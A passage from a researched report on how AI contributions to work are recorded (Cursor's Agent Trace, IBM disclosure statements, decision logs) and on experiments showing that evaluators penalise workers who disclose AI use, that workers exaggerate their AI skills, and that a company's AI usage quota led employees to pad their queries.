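Software projects can log AI's contributions in much finer detail, because they already save every change. In January 2026 the company behind the AI code editor Cursor published a draft standard for this, Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026). The coding tool writes the record, and the programmer doesn't have to do anything. Cursor's example contains these fields:

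| Field | Content in the example |
|---|---|
| Format version | 0.1.0 |
| Identifier | A unique code for this record |
| Time | January 23, 2026, 14:30 UTC |
| Version control | Git, with the code of the saved change |
| Tool | Cursor 2.4.0 |
| File | src/utils/parser.ts |
| Conversation | A link to the exchange that produced the code |
| Contributor | Type "ai", model Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Lines | 42 to 67 |
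| Content hash | A code for finding these lines again if they move |
| Related resources | A link to the working session |
| Metadata | A confidence of 0.95 and a workspace identifier |

The same record assigns lines 10 to 25 of a second file to OpenAI's GPT-4o. A contributor can be "ai", "human", "mixed" or "unknown".

To find out where a line of code came from, a reader looks up the saved change that last edited the line, then opens the trace for that change and finds the range that includes the line. Git, the most common system for tracking changes, has long had a command called "blame" for the first step. Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, points out that this command shows that someone changed a line but not whether it was a person, an AI or both. Agent Trace is also more precise than a commit trailer, a line at the end of a saved change's description that can name an AI tool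 as a contributor to the whole change.

A valid record needs only a version, an identifier, a time and the files with their line ranges. It can leave out the model, the conversation and even whether the contributor was a person or an AI. The draft also leaves open where to store traces and how to handle them when programmers rearrange a project's history. It is clearly early work, since its example uses the version number "0.1.0" even though its rules say version numbers should have two parts. In April 2026 Thoughtworks recommended that teams using coding agents assess the draft, and reported early support from the tools Cline, OpenCode and Git AI.

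### A consulting job under three schemes

Suppose a chain of gyms hires a consultant to find out why members are leaving, and the consultant decides to test whether a recent price rise is the cause. An AI agent, a program that carries out a long task by itself, writes 400 lines of code, runs the analysis and drafts a 5,000-word report concluding that the price rise is the cause. The consultant then finds two errors. The agent counted paused memberships as cancellations, and it included a gym that had closed, whose members had no choice about leaving. The consultant fixes each error by changing one line of code. The corrected analysis attributes few of the cancellations to the price rise, so the consultant rewrites the 300-word conclusion.

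In the format of IBM's mock-up, the statement would be the model's name followed by "Nc PAI Pm R". This means that AI created new content and did most of the work, a person prompted it, and a person reviewed and approved the result. All of that is true, but a careless consultant who gave the agent the same question, skimmed the draft and sent it off with both errors could attach the same statement.

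CreditMap's log would record the consultant's request and everything the agent produced in response. If the consultant explained the errors to the agent and had it fix them, the log would record that too, and the gym's managers could see who found the errors. If the consultant fixed them by hand, the software would have no request to intercept. CRediT alone would probably list the consultant under conceptualization, validation and writing, and leave out the agent.

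An Agent Trace record would attribute the 400 lines of code to the AI and name the model. If the consultant typed the two corrections, the tool could mark those lines as "human" or "mixed". If the consultant told the agent to make the corrections, those lines would stay marked "ai", and the consultant's share of the code would be zero.

| What happened | IBM statement | CreditMap log | Agent Trace record |
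|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant set the question | Shows only that a person prompted the AI | Keeps the request | Keeps it only behind the link to the conversation |
| Agent drafted and ran the analysis | Shows new content, mostly by AI | Keeps each step | Keeps the lines of code |
| Consultant corrected two errors | Shows only that a person reviewed the work | Keeps the corrections if they went through the agent | May show who changed the lines, but not why |
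| Consultant rewrote the conclusion | Loses it | Loses it if the consultant used an ordinary word processor | Loses it unless the report is in the software project |

The two corrections are the best evidence from this job for a client deciding whether to hire the consultant next, because a weaker consultant would have been less likely to make them. But the short, readable statement leaves them out. The conversation behind the Agent Trace link might show them, if the consultant raised them there, but it would also contain the gym's membership data, so the consultant probably couldn't show it to anyone else.

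### Why shares of the work mislead

The consultant wrote 0.5% of the code by line count and 6% of the report by word count. Neither figure reflects that the original report gave the client the wrong answer.

People who build AI products can also find it hard to separate their own contributions from the AI's. *Exploring Industry Practices and Perspectives on AI Attribution in Co-Creative Use Cases* (He and Do) reports interviews with 12 people who work on such products at a large multinational company. One participant described working out how the ideas fit together and then having AI write the text: "100% of the text is AI, but the thoughts are mine". Another asked an AI for a chart, then for labels, then for a closer view, and wondered whether the result was entirely AI-generated or whether the instructions counted as a human contribution.

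Choosing and checking AI output can leave no trace in the finished work. Someone who asks for five drafts and picks the only good one ends up with a text written entirely by AI. If a consultant spends a day checking an analysis and finds nothing wrong, the analysis doesn't change, and any count of lines or words contributed is the same as if the consultant had never looked.

Edited passages don't have a single author either. Suppose the agent wrote "The price rise caused most of the cancellations" and the consultant changed "most" to "few". The standard measure of such edits in machine translation research is the number of changes divided by the length of the corrected text. Here that is one change in eight words, or 12.5%, although the change reverses the sentence's meaning. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) notes that translation researchers also measure the time, keystrokes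 and mental effort that editing takes. Those measures are closer to what the editor contributed, but slow editors would score higher than quick ones. Agent Trace avoids the calculation by labeling such passages "mixed", which covers both a person's edits to AI code and an AI's edits to a person's code.

Some products go further and remove the marks that identify AI work. He and Do describe data tools that color the table cells an AI has filled in and clear the color once a person has reviewed or revised them. This shows people using the table which cells still need checking, but it also means that nobody can later tell the reviewer's work from the AI's.

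Counting words can also understate the AI's part. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) argues that methods for tracing edits start after the goals of the work are set, and so miss who shaped those goals. Its method, applied to 638 logs of real collaborations, breaks the goals into specific requirements and traces each one back through the conversation. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) summarizes such findings as showing that AI seems to have little influence on the overall direction, but more on smaller requirements that users don't always notice. In the gym example, the agent might have decided how many months without a visit counts as leaving. If the consultant never noticed, an honest statement would still give the consultant credit for the study's design.

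### Recording decisions instead

Some newer proposals record individual decisions instead of the shares of work done by the person and the AI. *Who Did the Thinking*, from the UC OSPO Network, describes TRACE, a protocol that runs alongside an AI tool during research. For each choice of method, it records whether the person or the AI proposed the approach and whether the proposal was requested.

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) proposes a report that software writes from the record of a finished collaboration. For each turning point, the report gives the decisive quotation, what the person contributed, what the AI contributed, and what the AI could have done better. It gives no overall AI share, on the grounds that a correction to an idea and thousands of lines of generated code cannot be measured on the same scale. For the gym job, such a report would probably have an entry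 for each of the two errors, so it would preserve what the IBM statement loses and still be short enough to read.

The person decides beforehand how bluntly the report should name the AI's mistakes and how much private material it may include. This is reasonable between research partners, but a worker who uses the report to win clients would have an incentive to choose the blunt version, because each AI mistake it names would count as one the worker caught.

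Even a complete and honest log of one AI tool can credit a person with work that another AI did. A consultant working on a draft with one AI could ask a second AI to find errors in it, then pass the answers to the first. The first AI's log would show the consultant catching the errors. This needn't matter to a client who wants reliable reports, because the consultant can do the same on the next job. But it would mislead a client who wants someone able to catch errors without AI.

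### How far a reader can trust the record

A more basic weakness of statements that workers write themselves, such as IBM's statements and the AIA badges, is that they are as easy to fake as the free "written without AI" mark. If "primarily human-created" wins more work than "primarily AI-generated", workers can select it even when it is false, because the questionnaire includes no way to verify their answers.

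Even honest workers can make mistakes when they report their AI use. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) found that people misremember what they made with AI and what they made without it, so a freelancer who fills in a disclosure form for a portfolio piece from last year is partly guessing. Logs solve the memory problem and make some lies harder, but they also record much more about how people work than many would want a client to see.

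### Whom the schemes serve

None of these proposals was designed for employers comparing applicants. CRediT comes closest, because it was meant partly for assessing researchers. IBM's toolkit and the AIA badges are for the audience of a finished work and for authors who want to be open with that audience. CreditMap and TRACE are for research teams and anyone auditing their work.

Agent Trace is for software teams that need to find out where a piece of code came from, for instance when it breaks. Cursor explicitly excludes judging the quality of contributions from its aims. One product manager told He and Do that such detailed records might be most useful in court, to show who was responsible. Knowing that the AI wrote a particular line is enough for that purpose, but an employer would want to know whether the programmer understood the line.

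*When No One Owns the Judgment* adds that a trace can't settle whether using AI should reduce someone's professional credit, because that depends on the norms of the setting. The trace would look the same whether a translator who used AI for a first draft had followed the agency's instructions or broken its rules.

None of the schemes is specific to résumés or portfolios, and it isn't clear whether any such scheme is in use. A designer could attach an IBM statement to every piece in a portfolio, but an employer who sees such statements from only one applicant can't tell whether that applicant relied on AI more than the others or was just more open about it.

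## How evaluators judge work labelled as AI-assisted

In most experiments, evaluators who learn that AI helped with a piece of work think less of the person who made it or offer less money for it. This effect is called the disclosure penalty. Researchers usually measure it by showing everyone the same work and changing only what they say about AI, so differences in the work can't explain the result.

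When researchers randomly assign AI-assistance labels to work, they can measure how much a label changes evaluators' judgments, but not whether the change makes those judgments more accurate, because a random label is unrelated to anyone's ability.

### Identical code

Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research*, asked 1,026 engineers to review the same short piece of Python code. They told some reviewers that another engineer had written it with AI assistance, and others that the engineer had written it without. Reviewers who thought AI had helped rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average.

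*Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025) reports that reviewers rated an engineer's competence lower when they believed the code was AI-assisted, with the average falling from 6.80 to 6.18 on an 11-point scale. This effect is modest relative to how much reviewers' ratings vary. A randomly chosen reviewer who believed the code was unaided would give the engineer a higher rating than one who believed it was AI-assisted about 59% of the time. Reviewers' opinion of the code itself barely changed.

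The fall was 0.83 points when the supposed author was a woman and 0.41 when it was a man. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that chance alone would produce a gap that large nearly one time in ten, so the evidence that women face a larger penalty is weaker than the doubling implies. In HR Reporter's *‘Competence penalty’*, co-author Phyliss Jia Gai says that men faced no penalty, which doesn't fit the 0.41-point fall.

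Acar and colleagues also say the penalty was more severe for older workers. According to Çıtak, however, the experiment varied only the author's gender, and the evidence about age comes from usage records and a separate survey of 919 engineers. Engineers aged 32 or over expected a slightly larger penalty than younger ones, but both groups averaged below 2 on a 7-point scale, so a typical engineer expected little or no penalty.

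In a study at one large technology company, the clearest difference was between reviewers who had adopted the in-house AI coding assistant and those who hadn't. Non-adopters took off 0.90 points for AI use, while adopters made no detectable deduction. Male non-adopters took off 1.79 points when the author was a woman. Most engineers at the company were non-adopters, since only 41% had tried the assistant a year after its launch.

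### Trust in people who disclose

In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona report 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. In every experiment, people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI for a task such as grading students or writing a job application. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) gives three of the results: students had 16% less trust in a professor who used AI for grading, investors had 18% less trust in a firm whose advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients had 20% less trust in graphic designers who used AI.

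Schilke and Reimann also tested milder disclosures, such as saying that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had reviewed its output, but these still reduced trust. Trust fell most when someone else revealed the AI use, so people who hide it risk losing more trust than if they had disclosed it themselves.

Some of this distrust has little to do with ability. A student may believe a professor is able to grade essays well and still resent that the professor didn't read them.

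At Macquarie University in Sydney, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (2026), found a case in which a small amount of help did no detectable harm. They showed 547 people a short text in favor of remote work by someone called JT, either as a work email or as a social media post. After reading it, participants learned that JT had written it alone, that JT had used AI to refine and present the ideas, or that AI had written it without JT's oversight. They then rated JT's trustworthiness from 1 to 7:

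| Who wrote the text | Work email | Social media post |
|---|---|---|
| JT alone | 5.53 | 5.59 |
| JT with AI help | 5.38 | 4.80 |
| AI alone | 4.11 | 4.15 |

For work emails, the difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance. Participants were also about as willing to rely on the information in an AI-assisted text as in one that JT wrote alone. The low scores in the last row are easy to justify, since someone who sends out an opinion written by AI without supervision may not hold that opinion.

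The same participants then answered general questions about disclosure. On average, they rated its importance at 5.40 out of 7 and predicted that seeing a disclosure would make them view a text neither more negatively nor more positively (4.17, where 4 is neutral). Yet as a group they had held AI use against JT minutes earlier. An employer who asks applicants to disclose AI use and sincerely promises not to mind could misjudge their own reaction in the same way.

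### Lower pay for the same work

The effects on pay are larger. In Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Penalization Effect*, 3,846 people took part in 11 experiments, most of which asked them to imagine running a business and paying a worker. In the first, they hired a freelance designer for an advertisement that would take about an hour. They offered $47 on average when nobody mentioned AI, and $33 when the designer had asked to use AI and they had agreed. Later experiments changed the kind of worker and the kind of payment:

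| What participants decided | No mention of AI | Worker used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fee for a new freelance designer | $47 | $33 |
| Bonus for a freelance designer | $27 | $15 |
| Bonus for a salaried designer | $31 | $16 |
| Fee for a designer they had worked with for four years | $53 | $40 |
| Bonus for an in-house web designer | $106 | $79 |

In another scenario, participants were told that their employees had become slightly more productive over the year. When given no reason for the gain, 79% wanted to raise the employees' pay. When told that it came mainly from AI tools the employer had provided, 52% did.

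In two of the experiments, participants set real bonuses for writers, using the researchers' money. Gig workers wrote posts promoting a fictional coffee maker, and the researchers picked four of similar length and quality. They labeled two of the four at random as AI-assisted and asked 140 people to divide a $1 bonus among the writers. The two writers with the AI label got 35 cents between them, and the other two got 65 cents. In the second experiment, 505 people each saw a single post and chose a bonus of up to $5. The average was $3.27 when they heard nothing about AI and $2.28 when they heard that the writer had used it.

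Clients may pay less for AI-assisted work without thinking less of the worker. If they think AI makes design quicker, they may offer even an excellent designer less, as they would for a shorter job. The first scenario gave the same one-hour estimate in both versions, but participants may have expected the AI-assisted hour to take less effort.

### Hiring people who use AI

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) examines whether such opinions affect who gets hired. It reports four experiments with 4,439 people. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes the experiments in detail.

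In one experiment, 497 people imagined using either an AI tool or an ordinary dashboard at work. Those who imagined using the AI tool expected others to find them lazier and less competent, and said they would be less likely to tell anyone about it. In a second experiment, 1,215 people read descriptions of employees who got help from AI, got help from another source, or got no help. Participants rated the AI users as lazier than both other groups, and as less competent, diligent and independent. The employee's age and gender made no difference.

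The third experiment was a hiring task. First, 801 people did a visual task and reported how often they used AI. Then 1,718 others acted as managers and chose between a candidate who used AI every day and one who never did. The managers' pay depended on how well the candidate they chose had performed. Managers who didn't use AI tended to pick the candidate who never used it, while managers who used it often were more likely to pick the daily user.

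This is better evidence about hiring than a rating of laziness, because the money gave managers a reason to choose carefully. But it concerns a person's habits rather than a piece of work labelled as AI-assisted, and a candidate who uses AI every day may differ in many other ways from one who never does.

In the last experiment, 1,006 people judged candidates for different tasks. For a manual task, such as taking notes by hand, participants who didn't use AI thought regular AI users were lazier and so a worse fit. For a digital task, such as sending personalized emails, the penalty disappeared, and AI users seemed slightly better suited than people who used ordinary office software.

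### Mandatory disclosure on Kickstarter

On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, people pledge their own money to projects that mostly don't exist yet. On August 29, 2023, the site began requiring creators to say whether and how they had used AI, in a public section of the project's page. Wang and Liang (2026) used this change in *How to Disclose?* to estimate how much disclosure hurts projects.

The researchers collected 35,832 projects that ended within about a year before or after the new rule. They counted a project as AI-related if its title or description contained any of a long list of terms, from "neural network" to "ChatGPT", and compared these projects with the rest. Before the rule, funding for the two groups moved in parallel. Afterwards, AI-related projects raised 39.8% less money and had 23.9% fewer backers than they would have if they had kept pace with the others. The estimates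 imply that AI-related projects went from raising about 25% more than otherwise similar projects to about 25% less.

Backers spent real money, but the comparison is much looser than in an experiment. About 15% of all the projects were AI-related, while only about 6% of those that ended after the rule carried an AI disclosure. If AI-related projects were as common after the rule as overall, only about four in ten disclosed anything. Some of the others were presumably products that openly contained AI, such as gadgets with machine learning, and backers would have learned little about those from the rule. A wave of poor AI projects in 2024, or backers tiring of AI, would also lower the funding figures. Funding moved in parallel before August 2023, but that can't rule out either explanation, so the 39.8% is probably not a good estimate of how much funding a creator loses by disclosing AI use.

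Wang and Liang had a language model score each disclosure and found that funding fell more where AI had produced most of the project's output. Clear, specific explanations reduced the loss, as did a personal and candid style, while very upbeat disclosures increased it. Four online experiments supported this pattern, using a language model to rewrite real disclosures and change one of these features at a time.

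This is compatible with Schilke and Reimann's finding that gentler wording didn't help, because the comparisons differ. Schilke and Reimann compared softened disclosures with no disclosure, whereas Wang and Liang compared good disclosures with bad ones. Evaluators can judge work more favorably when its disclosure is detailed rather than vague, but still less favorably than if nothing had been disclosed.

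### What evaluators infer from the label

An evaluator who lowers a rating might think the worker put in less effort, has less skill, or deserves less of the credit, or might distrust the output.

The evidence is most consistent for the inference about effort. Participants in Reif and colleagues' research called AI users lazy. In a 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann collected people's written reasons for distrusting AI users, then ran an experiment and a replication. Disclosure made a person's way of working seem less typical, and made the person seem less committed to the job and less authentic. These impressions accounted for the loss of trust. Schilke and Reimann focused on commitment instead of skill partly because disclosure can suggest either that the worker can now do more or that the worker can't manage alone.

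In practice, people often take the second view. The engineers did so when they gave the person who wrote the code a lower rating, even though they thought the code was fine. In Wang and Liang's online experiments, heavier AI use made people less willing to pledge money because the creator seemed less competent.

Kim and colleagues favor the explanation that people pay less for AI-assisted work because they think the worker deserves less credit. In one experiment, 303 participants set a designer's fee and then rated how much credit the designer deserved. Lower credit statistically accounted for about $6 of the $11 difference in fees. Because the ratings came second, some participants may have been justifying the fee they had already set. In another experiment, a contract weakened the link between credit and pay. The part of the pay cut associated with lower credit was about $17 when the designer's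 contract specified a $100 bonus, compared with $27 when the bonus was only customary.

Distrust of the output explains little of the penalty for disclosing AI use when evaluators can inspect the work. The engineers thought no worse of the code. Kim and colleagues still found a cut in real bonuses for the coffee-maker posts after controlling for how effective 30 independent judges had found each post. Distrust matters more when people pay in advance, as on Kickstarter, where Wang and Liang found that vague or gushing disclosures made people suspect the creator of using AI as deceptive marketing. An employer deciding whom to hire is closer to a Kickstarter backer than to a code reviewer, because the employer is also paying for future work.

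### Sensible inference and stigma

Reviewers can lower a rating because of an AI label without being prejudiced. Suppose half of a firm's engineers could write a certain piece of code unaided, and all of them could get it from an AI assistant. An engineer who writes it without AI must belong to the able half. If able and less able engineers use AI equally often, an engineer who produces the same code with AI still has only a 50% chance of belonging to that half. A reviewer judging ability without AI should therefore lower the rating by much more than 9%, while a reviewer predicting how the engineer will do next month with the same assistant has far less reason to lower it. "Competence" covers both, so the reviewers may have been rating different things.

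The same arithmetic can make an AI label hurt women more than men. A reviewer might wrongly believe that 60% of the men in the firm could write the code unaided but only 40% of the women. After seeing unaided code, the reviewer is convinced that its author is able, whether a man or a woman. With AI-assisted code, the reviewer can't tell and falls back on the old belief, so the estimated chance that the author is able is 40 points lower for a man and 60 points lower for a woman. Good unaided work had kept the reviewer's prejudice from affecting the rating. Something similar may have happened in the engineer study, where reviewers thought a woman had contributed 35% of the AI-assisted code and a man 40%. Adjusting for this difference, however, didn't remove the gap in competence ratings.

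Evidence on gender is mixed. Fortune (2026) reports a British survey in which 1,000 adults judged the same AI-assisted résumé under the name Emily or James. Respondents were twice as likely to doubt Emily's competence. One person wrote that "she can't even write a CV herself", while another thought James "just needed a bit of help". Reif and colleagues tested 384 different descriptions of employees and found no such difference.

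Evaluators disagree about identical work, which is the best sign that some of the penalty is mistaken. When engineers reviewed the same code with the same label, only those who hadn't adopted AI marked it down. If both groups were judging the same ability, they can't both have been right. In the hiring task, where money was at stake, managers who used AI and managers who didn't also leaned in opposite directions, so one group must have favored the kind of candidate who did worse at the visual task. The results don't show which group was wrong, and managers who use AI could be too generous to people like themselves.

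Paying evaluators to judge accurately doesn't remove the penalty either. In an experiment in Almog's *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2026), freelancers marked down colleagues for relying on AI, even though they could see how accurate each colleague had been and were paid only if the one they chose was accurate when repeating the same AI-assisted task. The penalty is therefore hard to explain as a sensible inference about the colleagues' ability with AI.

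Kim and colleagues tried to separate the effect of using AI from the effect of getting help in general. Participants offered a designer $48.60 for working alone, $35.30 for working with AI and $53.60 for working with another designer. If accepting help suggested incompetence, they argue, human help should have lowered the offer too. But participants may have added money to pay the second designer, so the experiment doesn't show what they thought of the first designer's skill.

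Reif and colleagues' digital task is a more convincing example of sensible reasoning. Participants adjusted their view of AI users to suit the job, as an employer who values ability with AI should do when the work allows its use. The penalty in manual tasks is harder to defend, because someone who writes emails with AI isn't obviously worse at taking notes by hand. Ratings for those tasks were lower because AI users seemed lazy.

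Evaluators can be right that a piece of work took little effort and still misjudge the worker's motivation. AI-assisted work often does take less effort, and before ChatGPT, effort on a proposal predicted good results on Freelancer.com. But a worker may use AI to get more done, and Reif told Dolan that it was ironic for people to see such a worker as less motivated. Judgments about credit concern what is fair for finished work, so a client can think a designer deserves little credit for one advertisement and still expect the next one to be just as good.

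For an employer, only the inference about skill is worth making, and only when the job requires ability without AI or the AI did the part of the work that used to show skill. The engineers had only a label to go on, so they had to guess how much of the code was the author's own, and their guesses varied with the author's gender.

### Whether the penalty will fade

Many people expect the penalty to disappear as AI use becomes normal. *Inspired or entitled?* (2026) argues that once AI tools are standard, using them reveals less about a person, and colleagues respond more to what the AI-assisted work achieves. The results from engineers and from the hiring task are consistent with this, since in both the penalty came from people who didn't use AI themselves.

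But people who took up AI early may already have had a better opinion of it. Those whose employers make them use it might still think less of others who use it. And not every study finds that users are lenient. Reimann told Ober that trust fell even among people who used AI frequently. *The transparency dilemma* reports that the penalty was smaller, but did not disappear, among evaluators with a favorable attitude to technology. In the Macquarie study, controlling for participants' experience with AI did not change the main results. One way to reconcile these findings is that AI users don't doubt a fellow user's competence but still feel that something is improper about the work.

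The most direct evidence from 2026 comes from an experiment by Atlassian, which makes workplace software. Between March 30 and April 7, it asked 961 American office workers to judge a colleague by an email summarizing a business proposal. Everyone read the same email, with a note that either said the colleague had used AI or didn't mention AI. Participants were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a prominent project when the note disclosed AI use. In a separate Atlassian survey that spring, 94% of American office workers said they used AI at work, so near-universal use had not removed the penalty. Atlassian also says that participants rated the colleague who used AI as "10x lazier", but the ratio is presumably so large because very few participants found the colleague lazy when the note didn't mention AI.

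The colleague's explanation for using AI made some difference. When the colleague wrote that using AI supported the team and the client, 51% of evaluators would recommend them, compared with 43% when the colleague wrote that AI had saved time. Both rates were lower than for the colleague who said nothing about using AI.

Participants also described their own team's attitude to AI. Among those whose workplaces celebrate AI use, the impression of laziness almost vanished, and the AI user seemed more efficient than the colleague who hadn't mentioned AI. Atlassian concludes that companies should change their culture. That may be right, but participants weren't randomly assigned to their workplaces. The workplaces that celebrate AI use are concentrated among technology companies, whose staff may see AI differently regardless of their team's culture.

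Judgments also depend on the task. In *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* (University of Kent, 2025), Claessens, Veitch and Everett found that people were criticized far less for handing AI practical tasks, such as writing code or organizing schedules, than social ones. A cover letter is partly social, since it is supposed to show that the applicant cares about the job. Evaluators could therefore remain suspicious of AI use in cover letters after they have accepted it in spreadsheets.

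Whether the penalty for using AI fades may depend on its cause. If AI users lose trust because their way of working seems unusual, that part of the penalty should shrink as more people work like them. Doubts about commitment and sincerity could last longer. The sensible inference about ability without AI shouldn't fade while some people still work unaided, because AI-assisted code doesn't show whether its author could have written it alone. If everyone uses AI, the label becomes uninformative, and employers who need that ability will have to test for it. In an article for the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann say it is unclear whether the penalty will fade over time.

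### From ratings to hiring decisions

Most of these experiments asked strangers to judge someone from one piece of work and a sentence about AI, so the disclosure was hard to overlook. Employers also have a career history and usually an interview. Reif told Dolan that the penalty might be weaker when evaluators already know the person. Kim and colleagues found nearly the same pay cut for a designer of four years' standing as for a new one, but their participants had only imagined the four years.

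People who recruit for a living may also react differently from survey participants. The human resources staff who graded Dutch students' cover letters didn't give lower grades to letters they knew had been written with ChatGPT's help. Recruiters in another experiment preferred applicants who listed AI skills on their résumés, though a recruiter who likes seeing "experienced with AI assistants" in a list of skills could still dislike seeing "written with AI" under the cover letter.

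Each figure also depends on what disclosure was compared with. Acar and colleagues told reviewers either that AI had helped or that it hadn't. Most of the pay experiments, and Atlassian's, compared disclosure with saying nothing, which is closer to the choice an applicant faces. But saying nothing protects an applicant only while evaluators assume it means no AI was used. An employer who already suspects everyone of using AI learns less from a disclosure and should penalize it less.

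Competition may make the penalty larger. When Kim and colleagues' participants saw one post alone, the AI label cut the bonus by 30%. When they divided a fixed sum among four writers, those with the label got 46% less than those without. Part of this increase arose because any money withheld from one writer had to go to another. A job opening is also fixed, but one applicant gets all of it, so a small penalty that would hardly matter in an annual review can decide between two otherwise equal applicants.

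## Why workers exaggerate AI skill and AI use

Evaluators tend to mark work down once they know AI helped with it, which gives workers a reason to keep quiet about AI, and many do. But many also admit to claiming more skill with AI than they have, or to pretending they use it more than they do. They do this partly because some recruiters prefer applicants who list AI skills, and partly because some employers count how often their staff use AI.

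### What a line about AI skills is worth

In *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, Fabian Stephany, Ole Teutloff and Angelo Leone measured how much listing AI skills improves an applicant's chance of an interview. In August and September 2025, they showed pairs of invented résumés to 1,725 people with hiring experience, mostly in Britain and the United States, and had them choose which applicant in each pair to interview. The jobs were office assistant, graphic designer and software engineer. Some résumés didn't mention AI, some listed AI skills without a certificate, and others listed them with a certificate from LinkedIn, a university or a technology company.

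A recruiter who didn't care about AI skills would pick each of two otherwise equally qualified applicants half the time. Listing AI skills raised an applicant's chance of being picked by roughly 8 to 15 percentage points. Software engineers gained the most. They were picked about 60% of the time when they listed AI skills without a certificate, and about 71% of the time with a LinkedIn certificate. Listing AI skills without a certificate barely helped graphic designers. In written comments, 44% of the recruiters for graphic design jobs were negative about AI skills, compared with fewer than 25% for each of the other two occupations.

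AI skills also helped applicants at a disadvantage, such as older ones. Without AI skills, an applicant of about 60 beat an otherwise similar 32-year-old only 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the job. Older software engineers with a university or company certificate in AI won close to half the time.

Certificates generally added little to a bare claim of AI skill. Among older and less educated applicants, a LinkedIn certificate did slightly worse than a bare claim in all three jobs. The researchers single out university certificates as especially valuable to office assistants without a degree, but in their main estimates the advantage over a bare claim is small enough to be due to chance. Anyone can easily type "prompt engineering for office tasks" into a résumé, and recruiters rewarded those words almost as much as a certificate.

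Rewarding a claim they haven't checked can still make sense for recruiters. Suppose 40 of every 100 applicants can automate reports with AI and say so, and a third of the other 60 falsely say the same. Then 60 applicants make the claim, 40 of them truthfully, and nobody who stays silent has the skill. A recruiter who prefers those who make the claim will usually be right. The claim becomes worthless only if nearly everyone makes it.

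### Résumés sent to real employers

In *The Elusive Returns to AI Skills*, Firpo, Niemann and Danilov (2025) tested how employers who believed the applicants were real responded to AI skills on résumés. Between March and November 2021, they sent 1,185 applications to entry-level vacancies in Britain, one per company. A random half of the résumés mentioned AI skills such as machine learning or IBM Watson, along with an online course. Otherwise, the résumés for each type of job were identical.

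| Type of job | Interview invitations with AI skills | Interview invitations without | Any positive reply with AI skills | Any positive reply without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 16% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Engineering | 10% | 4% | 20% | 8% |
| Human resources | 9% | 6% | 12% | 15% |
| Finance | 3% | 3% | 6% | 6% |
| Logistics | 9% | 13% | 21% | 18% |
| IT | 5% | 10% | 13% | 20% |
| All | 8.8% | 7.3% | 16.2% | 13.4% |

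The overall differences could easily be due to chance. Applicants for marketing and engineering jobs got at least twice as many positive replies when they listed AI skills. Taken alone, each gap is probably too large to be due to chance, but these are the best two of twelve comparisons, and each rests on about 100 applications with AI skills and 100 without. The invitation rate in IT halved when applicants listed AI skills, but this is more likely due to chance than to IT departments disliking those skills.

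The reward for listing AI skills is probably bigger in a survey than in a real vacancy. Stephany's recruiters had to pick one of two applicants, and when the two were equally qualified, AI skills were almost the only basis for choosing. A real employer compares many applicants who differ in many ways, so one line about AI will rarely decide the outcome. A survey participant also loses nothing by believing a false claim, whereas an employer who believes one wastes an interview or makes a bad hire. In a 2026 survey for Deloitte's *Managing disinformation at scale*, 95% of executives were concerned about the accuracy of their data on candidates' skills.

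People who hire may also misjudge their own behavior. Firpo and colleagues showed the résumés from their study to 771 people with hiring experience and asked how many of 50 employers had invited each applicant to an interview. The average guess was about 31 for the résumé with AI skills and 29 for the one without, but the true figure was about 4 for both. More than 95% of these participants remembered which résumé had mentioned AI, so the skills were easy to notice when reading two résumés carefully, though a recruiter skimming many might have missed them.

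However, the results of the two experiments are closer than they look, because the British experiment could well have missed an effect as strong as the one in the survey. A recruiter who picks the AI-skilled applicant 60% of the time favors that applicant by odds of 1.5 to 1. If AI skills multiplied the odds of a real invitation by the same 1.5, the British rate would have risen from 7.3% to about 10.5%. That is a gain of 3.2 points, and the experiment was too small to reliably detect gains below 4.2 points.

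The British applications also went out more than a year before ChatGPT, when "AI skills" meant something more technical and fewer employers needed them. An applicant today probably gains something by listing AI skills, especially in software. Microsoft, which sells AI tools, funded the recruiter survey through its AI Economy Institute, and the gain in real hiring could be much smaller than 8 to 15 points.

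### A target of 200 queries a month

Employees may need to show that they use AI, whether or not they are good at it. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a medical-device company in China that built an AI assistant for finding and summarizing technical documents, customer records and regulations. In March 2025, the company opened it to about 5,000 employees outside production, such as sales, research and administrative staff. By the end of the month, only 15% had tried it.

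The chief executive's office then ordered all of them to submit at least 200 queries a month. Employees who missed the target got a formal warning the first time. Those who kept missing it had to pay a 200 yuan fine, about 2% of average monthly pay.

The order got people to try the assistant, and 59% had used it at least once by the end of June. But many employees seem to have been filling a quota, judging by the company's logs of the text and time of every query. Among employees who used the assistant in a given month, 12% stopped at exactly 200 queries and only 5% went beyond 220. Employees submitted about 3% of the month's queries on each working day in the first half of the month, and 7% to 8% a day in the last few days before the deadline.

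The content of the queries supports the same conclusion. Under the 200-query target, 31% of queries either exactly repeated one the employee had already asked that month or had nothing to do with work. A language model labeled the queries unrelated to work, and its labels closely matched those of human readers on a sample of 1,000.

This 31% is only a rough measure of padding. Someone who repeats a question may want a better answer. But employees count as genuine users if they reword an old question or ask about a product they already know well, so the true share could be higher.

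Employees complained that 200 queries took too much time, and in July headquarters lowered the target to 100 without looking at the logs. It announced the change in a memo, which some branches treated as a new rule and others as a guideline that needed confirming. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 switched immediately, 8 switched later in the year, and 15 were still enforcing the old target in December. This accident let Gong and colleagues compare employees working under different targets in the same month.

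| Employees' use of the assistant | Target of 200 | Target of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Active users who stopped exactly at the target | 12% | 11% |
| Active users who exceeded the target by more than a tenth | 5% | 25% |
| Queries that were repeated or off-task | 31% | 18% |

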